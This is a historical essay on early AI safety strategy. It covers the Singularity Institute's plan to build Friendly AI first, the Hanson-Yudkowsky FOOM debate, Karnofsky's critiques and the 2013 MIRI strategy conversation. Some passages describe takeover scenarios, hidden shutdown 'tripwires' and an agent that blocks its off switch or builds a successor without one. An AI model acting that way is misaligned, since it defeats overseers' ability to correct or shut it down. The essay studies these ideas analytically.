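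Yudkowsky could not turn this into a proof, and he told Baez why. An AI that rewrites itself safely would want to prove that its new version is sound, and if the new version reasons as the old one does, the AI has to trust its own proofs. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, makes this a problem. If a proof system at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic can prove "if P is provable in this system, then P is true", it can also prove P itself. A system that could prove that statement for every P could therefore prove anything, including that 0 equals 1. Yudkowsky did not know how to design a self-modifying AI that could examine itself and still trust its conclusions.

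All this makes a strong case that safety is part of the design, but it hurts the plan as much as it helps, because the more safety constrains the design, the longer a careful team will take. Legg argued that a small group working on a harder version of the problem, with fewer methods available, was unlikely to get there first. Another commenter answered that in that case "we're all doomed". That conclusion follows if the premises are true, but it doesn't rebut Legg's objection. Yudkowsky himself advised ignoring rivals and time pressure, because otherwise nobody could see what the problem required. That is probably good advice for research, but it fits poorly with a plan that depends on being first.

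Goertzel agreed that the institute's conclusion followed from its premises but rejected the premises. He did not believe that an AGI without a provably Friendly design would probably take off fast and then probably be bad for people.

Yudkowsky supported the idea of a decisive lead with a more detailed version of the takeoff in his first plan. An AI works out how proteins fold, has the parts for some simple protein machinery delivered by courier, and uses the machinery to build nanotechnology, in perhaps a week. To a mind a million times faster than ours, that week would feel like more than 19,000 years. He argued that physics allows a much faster mind because neurons fire at most about 200 times a second and their signals travel at only about 150 metres per second. But the first AGI might not run anywhere near the speed physics allows. A small team's first AGI might well think more slowly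 than its programmers, if it used every computer they had. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that one project could advance faster than the rest of the world, and argued with Yudkowsky about it in the exchange that became *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

The weakest step in the argument is the belief that the institute would be the careful group. Dai notes that people tend to see themselves as careful and others as reckless, and a small team in a hurry has few ways to find out that it is wrong. He once asked Yudkowsky how anyone would catch his mistakes if he was the only philosopher on the team. Cryptographers have published security proofs, let the whole field look for flaws, and learned years later that an assumption was false, even though their problem was simpler and far more people were checking.

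One defender of the plan answered that a team can try to solve the problem and build nothing if it fails. The institute roughly followed this approach, since by 2004 it was refusing to start without a theory of Friendliness. But this doesn't protect the world from a team that wrongly thinks it has succeeded, which was Dai's worry. The institute had no plan for outside review that would have caught such an error.

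### "'Someone' is us"

These objections had not changed the aim by 2011. In a video from that year, quoted in a reply to Dai's post, Yudkowsky said his job was to figure out how to build a Friendly AI and then build one. He summed up the reasoning behind the institute as "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us."

He told Baez that he still thought self-improving AI was the best way to make sure that intelligent life survived and kept its values. First he would finish a book on rationality, because he had spent years failing to get people involved and had decided he needed to start with the basics. Then he would study mathematics for at least a year and work out a theory of how self-modifying systems should make decisions. After that he would implement the theory and run the AI, "at which point, if all goes well, we Win".

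He still expected the team to be small. In another interview he said that saving the human species would come down, metaphorically, to "nine people and a brain in a box in a basement". He thought people imagined a Manhattan Project, or a whole country's computers, because they did not understand the problem and wanted to throw something large at it. In his view, understanding was what mattered, but too many people having it was itself dangerous, because one of them could use it to put together a simpler AI that destroyed the world. He wanted to keep the knowledge within a group small enough to contain no defectors.

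The institute had first chosen a small team because of its new theory of AI. It now also saw a small team as a safety measure, since leaving people out could prevent a betrayal. But a smaller team had fewer people to notice mistakes.

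## The debate over whether one project could outrun the world, 2008–2013

The case for building Friendly AI first depended on the first project getting far ahead of the rest of the world, which Robin Hanson doubted would happen. He and Yudkowsky, who wrote for the same blog, argued about it in a long series of posts in late 2008, and again in June 2011 before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street. Their 2013 book contains both exchanges.

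Yudkowsky claimed that AI development would probably at some point produce "a fast, local increase in capability", which he nicknamed "FOOM". He meant that, over weeks or hours, one project's AI would become able to quickly make technological advances that would take people decades. He said that most critics objected to "fast", while Hanson objected to "local".

Hanson also found the speed hard to believe. Speed affects whether a takeoff stays local, since rivals cannot react to something that is over in a week. Yudkowsky later said that his argument would still work if the takeoff lasted two years. Hanson replied that if people noticed the AI after one year, they would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of". A slower takeoff could therefore still be local, but the project might have to stay hidden.

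Hanson expected machine intelligence to transform the world, and thought the world economy might start growing a hundred to a thousand times faster sometime in the next century. But he expected many people and firms to share in the growth, as they had before. The first humans displaced all their rivals, but farming spread about half by farmers taking land and half by their neighbours copying them and interbreeding with them. Industry gave northern Europe an advantage, but it still needed the wider economy, and others could copy it. Hanson thought the first movers' advantage had shrunk because information leaked more easily. The trend is plausible, but it rests on three cases, and the one that involved a new kind of mind, the first humans, supports Yudkowsky's view.

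### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool. Occasionally a set of tools improves quickly because each one helps improve the others, and UberTool has found such a set. It may sell a few minor patents, but it keeps its main improvements secret and uses each generation of tools to build the next. It reveals itself only when its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. If nothing would, he saw no reason to believe the same story about a small team with an AI.

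The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could make people better at thinking, and so better at designing computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart understood the most powerful invention of his century earlier than almost anyone, and he had a skilled team for years. But the tools they built did not make them radically more productive, even at improving those tools. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that visiting the future to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

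Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have outrun the world, but for different reasons. He argued that most of the work of writing or inventing happens in parts of the brain that nobody can see or adjust. If a word processor helps with only a tenth of the work its designer imagines, an expected gain of 20% becomes 2%, which leaves little to reinvest. A small team also gets most of its technology from outside. If it makes only 1% of the progress it uses, becoming 50% more productive speeds up its overall progress by just 0.5%. The argument would change if UberTool were itself a mind that could take over more and more of the work done outside the team.

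This explains Engelbart's failure well, but an AI team that buys its chips, reads other people's papers and relies on its own programmers is in much the same position as Engelbart until its AI can do most of that work. In his answer, Yudkowsky describes what happens after that point, but he gives no reason to expect a small team to reach it first.

### Content or architecture

The two men also disagreed about what makes a mind powerful. Hanson distinguished a system's architecture, the few basic design choices that everything else depends on, from its content, the many small, separable things it knows and can do. He thought that most ability comes from content and that content takes a long time to accumulate.

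Hanson took this partly from Lenat. Lenat had concluded from Eurisko that AIs learn slowly because they know so little, and had started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand until a program knew enough to read and learn for itself. Yudkowsky thought that Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, and that Lenat was wasting his life on Cyc. Hanson pointed out that someone who admired Eurisko that much should take seriously what its creator had learned from it.

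Yudkowsky thought that Cyc contained almost no real knowledge. He proposed testing a program by replacing every English name in it with a meaningless symbol and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play as well as before, while Cyc might only be able to count. Hanson replied that people couldn't hold a conversation either if every word they heard were replaced this way. His objection to the test was right, but it doesn't show that Cyc understood anything.

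Hanson compared a mind to New York. Anyone can find faults in the city's layout, but few people would move to a better-planned city in the desert, because they want to be where the other people are. He also argued that twenty deep insights that each doubled an AI's power would multiply it by about a million, which he thought was nowhere near enough. An AI that started at the level of one person would need about 33 doublings to match the world's nearly ten billion people. Hanson had seen no such run of insights in AI research, only endless rearrangements of a few old ideas.

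Yudkowsky guessed that about ten more major insights would be enough to build a mind. He argued that the human genome is only about 750 megabytes, most of it junk, so the design of the brain can't be very complicated. But the genome describes the brain of a newborn, who needs about twenty years of learning from other people before doing any research. A short design may also be very hard to find. Yudkowsky accepted this last point and said that whether compact insights exist and whether anyone will find them soon are separate questions.

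### Whether improvements spread

Hanson expected AI developers to copy one another's improvements, which would make it hard for any one of them to get far ahead. He said new technologies usually start in a confusing variety of forms and then settle on a few standard designs. Once that happened, AI developers could share content, and the whole industry might grow very quickly together. Rival firms could also buy shares in one another, so that each would gain if another won.

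Yudkowsky saw little sharing in the AI research of 2008, when no one could buy ready-made knowledge and plug it into a new program. Even two AIs with the same design, he thought, might store what they learned about apples in what amounted to different languages. Code improvements would be even harder to transfer between AIs with different designs. The improvements, and the further improvements they made possible, would therefore tend to stay inside one project.

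This was a fair description of the AGI projects he had seen at conferences. But none of them had anything close to an AGI, so there was no successful design for the others to copy. Hanson similarly said that visionaries tend to choose incompatible approaches, while commercial software developers try much harder to follow standards.

Yudkowsky added that humans would not be saved if AIs shared improvements with each other. People could not install the improvements in their own brains, so the AIs as a group would leave them behind, and might then find it convenient to get rid of them. Hanson replied that the AIs would still need property rights and other institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and that exterminating humans would threaten those institutions. Whoever was right, a scenario in which AIs share improvements weakens the case for building first, because that case depended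 on a lead big enough to stop careless projects.

### Evolution and compound interest

Yudkowsky's main precedent for rapid improvement was human evolution. He assumed that natural selection, which has no foresight, had put roughly constant pressure on our ancestors' brains. The later steps towards humans did not take ten times as long as the earlier ones. A human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same layout, but only humans have science. He concluded that evolution had not reached diminishing returns in improving brains before human level and, as in his first plan, he saw no reason for an AI to stop there.

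Hanson thought the difference in brain size was far from enough to show this. He suggested that humans pulled ahead because language let them pass on and accumulate culture. If you gave a few people better brains and left them alone in a forest, he argued, the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because of everything it had already built up. On this view, human history is evidence for the importance of content. Yudkowsky's counterexample was Kanzi, an ape who learned a surprising amount while researchers were trying to teach his mother, but who never learned to do science. Culture seems to need the right kind of brain as well as a long time to build up, so the precedent partly supports both men.

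Yudkowsky also thought that self-improvement would change how progress accumulates. A bond that pays $10 a year yields $30 over three years if you spend the payments, but if you use them to buy more bonds, your income grows each year. People have long reinvested their discoveries in better tools and more knowledge, but never in better brains. An AI that rewrote its own methods would be improving the intelligence that makes the discoveries. Yudkowsky expected this process either to stop almost at once, as Eurisko had, or to explode, because growth at a pace comfortable for humans would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

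Hanson replied that economies are full of loops in which one thing speeds up another, and that these loops usually add up to steady exponential growth. He argued that one can always get explosive growth on paper by picking two things that help each other and ignoring everything that slows them down. He wanted to use only concepts that researchers had already tested on familiar cases.

Yudkowsky asked how computer chips would have developed if the researchers themselves had been running on the latest chips from 1970 on. Hanson referred him to his own economic model of machine workers. Yudkowsky read it and objected that it made those workers cheaper over time but did not include minds that think faster than people. Yudkowsky had the better argument, since even a well-tested model is little help if it omits the point in dispute. But he had no tested model of his own, and he said that nobody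 could calculate the course of a takeoff.

### "A brain in a box in a basement"

The scenario's nickname appears in a comment Yudkowsky wrote in November 2008 under his post about Engelbart. He said the question was whether "a brain in a box in a basement" could outrun human society. At Jane Street in 2011, he said he had stolen the phrase from someone he did not name.

Yudkowsky told the audience he imagined a team much like the "wannabe" AGI teams of the time, combining some deep new insights of its own with published ones. Hanson compared this to Captain Nemo inventing a whole submarine technology with a few companions on an island. When Yudkowsky stressed how much faster computers are than neurons, Hanson replied that everyone else would have fast computers in their basements too, so a general speed advantage over humans would not put one project ahead of the others.

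Hanson still thought there was a small chance that Yudkowsky was right, and said that somebody should work on it and that Yudkowsky looked like a good candidate. He was more wary of the plan to build AGI. In 2008 he had warned that most people who thought such a project could succeed would see it as an act of war, however kind its builders said the AI would be.

### Returns on thinking

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to turn the dispute into a research problem. He called the central quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional thinking a mind gains by using its thinking to make minds larger, faster or better designed.

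Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. In a reactor, *k* is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if *k* is below one and grows if it is above one. In Chicago *k* was 1.0006, and the neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If *k* had been 1.0006 without counting the late ones, the neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second, too fast for anyone to react. The example shows how a small difference in returns, or in delays, can separate a process that people can control from one they can't. He did not claim that AI behaves like uranium.

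He then described three possible worlds. In the "intelligence fizzle", *k* is below one. Each further gain takes exponentially more computing power, and millions of artificial geniuses achieve little more than a single one would. In the "intelligence combustion", *k* is slightly above one, and AIs speed up the whole economy until its doubling time is between a month and a year. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson. In the "intelligence explosion", the view he favoured himself, *k* is well above one, and the first AI to reach that point improves itself before anyone can build a new chip factory.

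He thought that many kinds of evidence bore on the question, including human evolution, the improvement of computer chips and the progress of chess programs. This evidence is hard to interpret. Chess programs need exponentially more computing power for steady gains, which seems to be evidence against an intelligence explosion. But Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 that this was because the programs search through moves by brute force, and that human players do better because they understand the patterns. The evolution of intelligence may also look easier than it was, because only a species that evolved intelligence can ask how hard it was.

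Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its assumptions about returns as explicit curves and say which of them history had ruled out. This would have been an improvement on trading analogies, but it would not have settled the argument with Hanson by itself, because high returns could speed up a single project or many at once.

### Keeping score

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, posted on LessWrong in 2023, compared the two men's records on smaller questions. To limit cherry-picking, it drew only on the 2013 book and mostly used predictions that the men had repeated and that later events could test. On each question, the winner was the man whose view would have left a believer less surprised by the outcome.

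| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc promising? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or computer copies of human brains? | AI | Brain copies, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Can AIs easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Do improvements spread between projects? | Rarely | Often | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
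| How much does existing human knowledge matter? | Little | A lot | Unclear |
| Does progress come from a few big insights? | Yes | No, from many small ones | Hanson, tentatively |

On the last question the author leaned towards Hanson, but would have leaned towards Yudkowsky if "a few insights" meant that a simple design would be enough. The author concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better overall, though weighting the questions differently could give anything from a tie to a clear win for Hanson. The result on computing power was especially bad for the small-team scenario. In 2008 Yudkowsky had guessed, with "no real numbers behind it", that a mind roughly as formidable as a human's could run on a 2008 desktop computer, or maybe even one from 1996.

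Commenters disputed several of the scores. Some thought Yudkowsky had won on sharing, since companies usually train a new language model from scratch and can't simply copy one model's knowledge into another. Others gave examples of researchers joining separately trained models, such as one for images and one for text. The first argument has some force for the knowledge inside a model, but much less for methods, which matter more for whether one project can get far ahead. Most developers had adopted the same basic design, the transformer, so an improvement to it could help all of them.

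One commenter argued that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from today's methods than from today's machines. The author admitted to probably preferring the paper that introduced the transformer over today's machines, but replied that deep learning took off in 2012 because researchers ran older methods on much more computing power. In a separate exchange, a commenter said that better algorithms had done more than cheaper computing. The reply was that between 2012 and 2020 algorithms became about 44 times more efficient, while the computing power used in a single training run grew more than 10,000-fold, partly because developers spent far more on each run.

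Another objection was that the scoring was too kind to Hanson, who had admired Cyc and seemed to expect a lot of custom engineering for each skill. This is partly right. Hanson had called it "pure fantasy" to think that feeding raw data into the right architecture could create human-level intelligence, and language models got much further that way than he would have predicted. But they did so by absorbing enormous amounts of human writing, which fits his view that content matters. Yudkowsky did not describe such systems either. He had expected an AI to take in content from the Internet, but he said he was "emphatically" not using neural networks, the method that made this work.

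One commenter wanted to postpone most of the verdicts because Yudkowsky had always expected things to change a lot by the time of an intelligence explosion. That is a good reason not to treat the score as a test of FOOM itself. The score is a better test of predictions about the years before, when a small team would have to keep up with everyone else, and Hanson was right on the questions that mattered most to whether it could.

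## How the institute stopped planning to build, 2011–2014

Hanson doubted that any single project could get ahead of the rest of the world. Potential donors had a narrower doubt, that this institute was likely to build anything. Holden Karnofsky made this objection most forcefully. He had co-founded GiveWell, which investigates charities and recommends a few to donors. In a GiveWell post (2010), he agreed that AI carried enormous risks and thought it a shame that many people laughed at the subject, but he didn't think giving to the institute would do much good.

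### A team that did not exist yet

In early 2011 Karnofsky interviewed several of the institute's staff, who told him that their ultimate mission was to get Friendly AI built before unfriendly AI. According to Karnofsky's notes, Yudkowsky was turning his online essays into two books on rationality, while other researchers worked on decision theory or tried to publish papers that would raise the institute's standing with academics. Nobody there was building Friendly AI yet, and the staff said they were still preparing for a project to do so, which could cost several million dollars a year once they had the right team. The institute was spending about $500,000 a year, and Peter Thiel had given it $250,000 the year before.

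Several million dollars a year was a lot for the institute, but very little for a project that had to reach AGI before any company or government did. The estimate made sense only if ideas were the main obstacle and computers were cheap, as the small-team scenario assumed.

Karnofsky wanted some evidence that the staff were unusually capable, such as patents, respected papers or a product that sold. He argued that if they had new insights into general intelligence, they should be able to make better software for speech recognition or translation along the way. The staff answered that they had often changed direction, and that Flare might have impressed people if Yudkowsky had not decided it was the wrong problem. They were also reluctant to release anything useful for building AGI, because someone less careful might use it. This is a coherent reason for secrecy, but it left donors unable to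 tell whether the team had any valuable secrets.

That May, Karnofsky phoned Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had become one of the institute's donors. In the edited exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Tallinn says that the institute's most important contribution so far was pointing out the problem. He now wanted it to build safety tools such as "tripwires", which would shut down an AGI if it behaved unexpectedly and which the AGI would not notice. Karnofsky thought this was like designing Facebook before the Internet was in use. Tallinn replied that he put his chance of dying in an AGI disaster at 10% or more, so he felt like someone with a terminal disease, who would rather look for a cure too early than do nothing.

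Dario Amodei, a young biophysicist who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. He suggested that Google or Facebook might soon come up with something that changed everyone's ideas about intelligent systems and made the institute's work irrelevant. Tallinn doubted this, except perhaps in Google's case, and thought neuroscientists and AGI start-ups were more likely sources. Both guesses look good now, since Google bought the start-up DeepMind in 2014.

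The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* of August 2011 has no step for building an AI. Its stated mission is to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence "benefits society", and it proposes to do so by solving problems in Friendly AI theory, attracting people and money, and running the organisation better. With another $500,000 a year, the institute would have hired two full-time researchers and taught a two-week summer programme for mathematically gifted teenagers. Yudkowsky told Baez the same year that he meant to implement his theory and run the AI, so the plan may have left out that step because it was many years away.

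### Karnofsky's critique

The most thorough criticism came in May 2012, when Karnofsky argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that the institute's plan, if it had any effect, would make a catastrophe more likely.

Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that the institute had built an AGI and had what it believed was an airtight argument that the AGI was Friendly. A hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. He thought that switching the AGI on would still have more than a 90% chance of ending as badly as an unfriendly AI would. He reasoned that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way, and this plan would risk the world on a theory that no experiment had tested. The 90% figure was an intuition, and he said he had no tight argument for it. But the institute could not easily dismiss the objection,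 because it taught that a small mistake in an AGI's goals could be fatal.

Karnofsky's alternative was what he called tool AI. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would work out the best action in the same way and then carry it out. He expected AGI to work like Google Maps by default, since most software already did. People could use such a tool to study Friendliness, and could test their ideas before building an agent. He also doubted that Friendliness theory would restrain anyone who released an agent to beat rivals to power, because such a person would already be ignoring ordinary caution and the theory would only slow the project down.

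Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, answered that "just make suggestions" sounds safe in English but may not be safe as a program. A program that can design a cure for cancer may produce a plan that no human can check. If its designers require it to make accurate predictions that the user understands, it may find bad ways to meet that requirement. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine replies that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient commits suicide, as the machine predicted, which ends the disease at no cost. Yudkowsky concluded that a team building a tool would need much the same specialists as a team building an agent. He also pointed out that plenty of software acts without asking, including the program that keeps a car from skidding.

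Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new executive director, added that if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh could still build an agent. Later events partly supported both sides. Companies first sold language models mainly as programs that answered questions, much as Karnofsky had expected, and then turned them into agents because agents could do more work.

Karnofsky's last main objection was that the institute's scenario required too many specific things to happen, including a sudden jump to AGI. He thought it more than 90% likely that the institute's distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant. In *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser (2012) answered that the danger did not depend on a fast takeoff. Machines would eventually do most tasks, they might not do what people wanted, and research could improve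 the odds of a good outcome. That is a good case for research, but not for building first, which made sense only if the first project could get far enough ahead to stop the others.

### A broader mission

Karnofsky also doubted that the institute was competent. It had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its annual budget was $541,080. It published little, and its staff spent much of their time on blog posts and rationality training. They seemed to believe that they were more rational than other people, but he saw no achievements to support this. He advised donors who cared about such risks to put their money in a fund and wait for a better organisation.

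Muehlhauser had read a draft and accepted many of these complaints. He explained that the institute had focused on building a community because, until very recently, it had too little money and too few interested people to start forming a Friendly AI team. The team would also need some exceptional mathematicians.

He also described the team's purpose differently. Its members would be experts on how a given mathematical design would affect the things people value, and they would study several approaches to AI, including tools. Such a team could be useful even if somebody else built the AGI. In a comment under the reply, Karnofsky distinguished three possible missions: to build a Friendly AGI, to develop a theory that other builders could use, or to reduce the risk by whatever means worked. He agreed that some of his criticisms applied less to a broader mission. But he thought donors should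 demand a more impressive organisation before funding a broad mission, because it is harder for them to check.

The assumption that AGI would need little hardware remained after the argument. When a commenter asked why governments could not ban dangerous AI research, Muehlhauser replied that nuclear weapons require rare materials and heavy equipment, whereas AI research requires "a few computers". He was thinking of research that anyone could do unnoticed, which described much of the field in 2012 but does not describe the training of today's most capable models.

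### Whose judgement the team could trust

Karnofsky had illustrated his first objection with a comment by Wei Dai, who feared that a proof of an AGI's safety might contain a mistake, or might be valid but rely on the wrong definition of "safe". Karnofsky thought even this understated the danger, because programmers might give the AGI exactly the values they intended and find out too late that those values were terrible.

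Dai raised a more general version of this worry in a long exchange with Muehlhauser in 2013. He argued that a team building Friendly AI would have to rely on many new philosophical ideas, and that nothing in the history of philosophy suggests anyone can quickly become justifiably confident in such ideas. Every reasonable safeguard he had seen proposed would at least double the resources the project needed, so a careful team would fall further behind people who did without such safeguards. Dai gave about even odds to a fast, local takeoff of the kind Yudkowsky expected, so his objection was not that the scenario was far-fetched.

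He also doubted that a partial success would be better than none. An AI with almost the right values might care about people in a distorted way and make them suffer, which could be worse than indifference. And he worried that some of the mathematicians the institute was trying to interest in its problems might move on to AGI research because they enjoyed it. If the institute later decided that building AGI was too dangerous, it could not make them stop.

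Muehlhauser conceded much in his reply. He said he had always thought that Friendly AI would take enormous resources, including far more careful scrutiny of philosophical arguments than philosophy departments provide. He saw only a slim chance that a non-profit would build it before the rest of the world built AGI, and thought that the institute's value probably lay elsewhere. He didn't believe that even Yudkowsky would go ahead if the evidence showed a good chance of an almost-Friendly disaster. He may have been right, but the decision would still depend on the judgement that Dai thought nobody should trust.

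### "As necessary"

The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and rewrote its bylaws early that year. Its new mission, which Muehlhauser quoted in a footnote to a post for MIRI, was to do research, raise awareness, advise people, and, "as necessary, implement a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane, stable goals".

He explained that the wording was a compromise. Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI, or a group that could take its place, creating Friendly AI. Muehlhauser was less confident that MIRI should try, and hoped it would never need to. He noted that few people gave a non-profit research organisation much chance of being first to build AI. But he would not rule it out, because he feared that powerful people would ignore the problem until AI was only a few decades away, when it would be very hard to finish the mathematics in time.

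Yudkowsky probably gave up little in the compromise. He had always argued that building an AGI was necessary because nobody else would take enough care. The bylaws made a bigger difference to everyone else at MIRI, who could now work there without expecting to build an AGI.

### The conversation of October 2013

On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met Karnofsky, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt to argue about MIRI's strategy. Amodei was by then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, where Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science. Karnofsky had called the meeting because he, Amodei and Steinhardt kept telling one another that MIRI's strategy was bad, without really knowing what it was. MIRI (2014) published a 62-page edited transcript.

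Yudkowsky began by saying that civilisation was not handling the problem, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He added that the work did not have to happen in MIRI's basement, but that any other project would have to care about safety from the start, and far more than any existing AI project did. He said he had never had much hope of approaching a random AGI team thirty years later with results that would make its machine safe.

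Muehlhauser thought that the quickest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", a clumsy patchwork. He thought a team that put safety first would design something very different, as engineers do for an autopilot. He was right about machine learning but less accurate about the patchwork, since the biggest gains came from training one general kind of neural network on more and more data. His forecast also implied that MIRI was less likely to succeed, because a careful team would have to take a slower route than its rivals.

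Yudkowsky said during the conversation that neural networks were still around but had "lost". Steinhardt told him that they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky tried to exclude deep belief networks, a recent kind he considered much less mysterious, but Steinhardt answered that these were neural networks under a new brand name. Steinhardt was right, and Yudkowsky had made a bad mistake for someone who hoped to reach AGI first.

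Amodei asked what would happen if somebody, probably Google, built a statistical visual system within ten or twenty years that was as good as the human visual cortex but that nobody fully understood. He didn't see why putting it into a larger AI should make the whole system dangerous, so he doubted that designers had to think about safety at the lowest level. His timing was good, since by 2015 programs made fewer mistakes than a person on a standard test of sorting photographs. Today's general models can answer questions about almost any picture, though Google is only one of several companies that make them.

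Yudkowsky's answer was milder than Amodei seems to have expected. He was "basically happy" to use such a module, provided it only formed beliefs and did not choose actions. He worried about the parts of an AI that could rewrite it. He thought people could reuse pieces of a big, messy system in a Friendly AI, but probably could not add Friendliness to the whole system afterwards. Steinhardt saw a trade-off, in which more technical work on safety would let designers add it later.

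Companies have since followed the approach that Yudkowsky warned against. They train a large network to predict text, then train it to behave well. This works well enough that hundreds of millions of people use the results, so Amodei and Steinhardt had the better idea of how builders would proceed. But the methods are still unreliable, and their success so far doesn't settle whether they would work for a superintelligence, which was Yudkowsky's question.

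Yudkowsky illustrated his fear with an AI that makes people happy because its goal is to see smiles. Once it becomes powerful enough, it covers the world with pictures of smiling faces. Amodei and Steinhardt thought this was a very strange machine, since it would need a detailed understanding of people to make them smile at all. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would fully understand the difference between a smile and happiness. The programmers would be the ones who were mistaken, because they had watched it make people happy thousands of times and drawn the wrong conclusion about its goal. His argument was better than his example. If an AI has a false belief, "reality bites back" and the AI can notice the error, but nothing similar happens if it has the wrong goal.

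They also disagreed about whether anyone could build an AI that simply answered questions. Steinhardt and Amodei found this fairly plausible. Yudkowsky thought that an AI with no goals of its own would take about fifty years longer than Friendly AI, because it could not help to design itself. Steinhardt pointed out that programmers already used software to help them write software. Language models have since learned to answer questions in plain English and to write much of the code at the companies that make them, without anyone first solving Friendly AI. Yudkowsky's estimate of fifty years was far too long, though people can dispute whether these models have goals.

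Karnofsky objected mainly to the size of the team. He thought Friendly AI was too hard for Yudkowsky and a few people he had trained, and that it had to become an academic field like string theory. Muehlhauser remarked that people often asked how a team at a non-profit could build Friendly AI before the rest of the world built AGI, and called this "quite a reasonable" objection. Yudkowsky said he didn't think in those terms, and that he saw a problem and tried to get resources for it.

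His better objection to an academic field was that it would teach everyone how to build AGI. He estimated that only a tenth of the work on Friendly AI concerned the AI's goals, and that the rest was building the other parts of the AI to an unusually high standard. He also could not see how the whole world would learn to build a Friendly AI when nobody had known how to build an ordinary AGI five years earlier. Karnofsky answered that people had sometimes agreed to hold back a dangerous technology until they were ready, often after a government took control of it. Neither of them had a plan for bringing about his preferred scenario, but Karnofsky's did not depend on one small team building AGI first and getting it right.

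Earlier in the conversation, Karnofsky had asked what Yudkowsky could do that good academics could not. Yudkowsky said that people who invented theories of Friendly AI almost never attacked their own ideas the way computer security experts do. Amodei objected that this was circular, because all the examples came from Friendly AI, where Yudkowsky judged which ideas were good. When Amodei asked for an example from another field, Yudkowsky did not give one. Dai's question about who would catch the team's mistakes still had no answer.

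In the last part of the conversation, they looked for problems to give to other people. Yudkowsky said the difficulty he had described to Baez, of an AI that must trust its own proofs, might not matter for building AGI. He valued it because it was precise enough for outsiders to work on. According to MIRI's summary, he thought MIRI would have to solve 50% to 80% of a problem before handing it to academics, while Amodei and Steinhardt thought a description in English would be enough.

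Yudkowsky proposed designing an agent that pursues a goal but does not stop anyone from pressing its off switch. Steinhardt suggested a program that checks an input at regular intervals and halts when it reads a 1. Yudkowsky objected that an intelligent agent would have a reason to put its hand in front of the switch, or to build a new machine without one. Steinhardt agreed that this was the hard version of the problem, and said several other problems had to come first.

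## DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic: building first with large budgets

Shane Legg told Yudkowsky in 2008 that a small group that waited for a theory of Friendliness was unlikely to build the first AGI. Two years later he co-founded DeepMind, which planned to build AGI without waiting for such a theory. OpenAI followed in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. The founders of all three companies feared what AGI might do if careless people built it. Like the Singularity Institute, they decided to build it themselves, but they raised enough money to try and the institute did not.

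### Legg's thesis and his objection to the plan

Legg worked as a software engineer, mostly for American AI companies, before starting a doctorate in Switzerland in 2003, according to *Machine super intelligence* (2009), Wood's notice for one of Legg's talks. His thesis was about AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, devised. AIXI considers every program that could have produced what it has observed and gives more weight to the shorter ones. It uses these programs to predict what will happen next and chooses the actions that should bring the most reward. No computer could run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs.

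Legg used the same mathematics to define intelligence. An agent's score is a weighted sum of the rewards it earns in every possible environment. Simpler environments count for more, because each extra bit in the shortest program that describes an environment halves its weight. In Patel's interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg admits that nobody can compute this score, and that the weights depend on an arbitrary choice of machine to run the programs on. But he thinks the theory is right on one important point, that a good enough predictor solves much of the problem of building an AGI, and he sees today's language models as predictors of this kind.

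Yudkowsky had dismissed the search for a single principle behind intelligence as "physics envy", but Legg had found one he liked in AIXI. AIXI also made large computers look more useful, since an approximation of it can improve by searching through more possibilities.

When Legg finished his doctorate, he won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He shared the institute's worries but disagreed with its strategy. In a 2009 blog post, quoted in the LessWrong post *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI*, he wrote that the institute seemed to trust only a centrally coordinated effort to build a provably correct system. He thought that relying on a single effort of this kind meant "almost certain failure". He wanted a parent organisation that would back several promising AGI teams and drop those that made no progress. It would develop general ideas about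 safety in the background and, once a team got close, focus on making that team's design as safe as possible.

This was a sensible answer to the worry that a careful team would be too slow, but it postponed most of the safety work until the design was nearly finished. Yudkowsky thought that would be too late, and a fast takeoff would leave little time for the work anyway.

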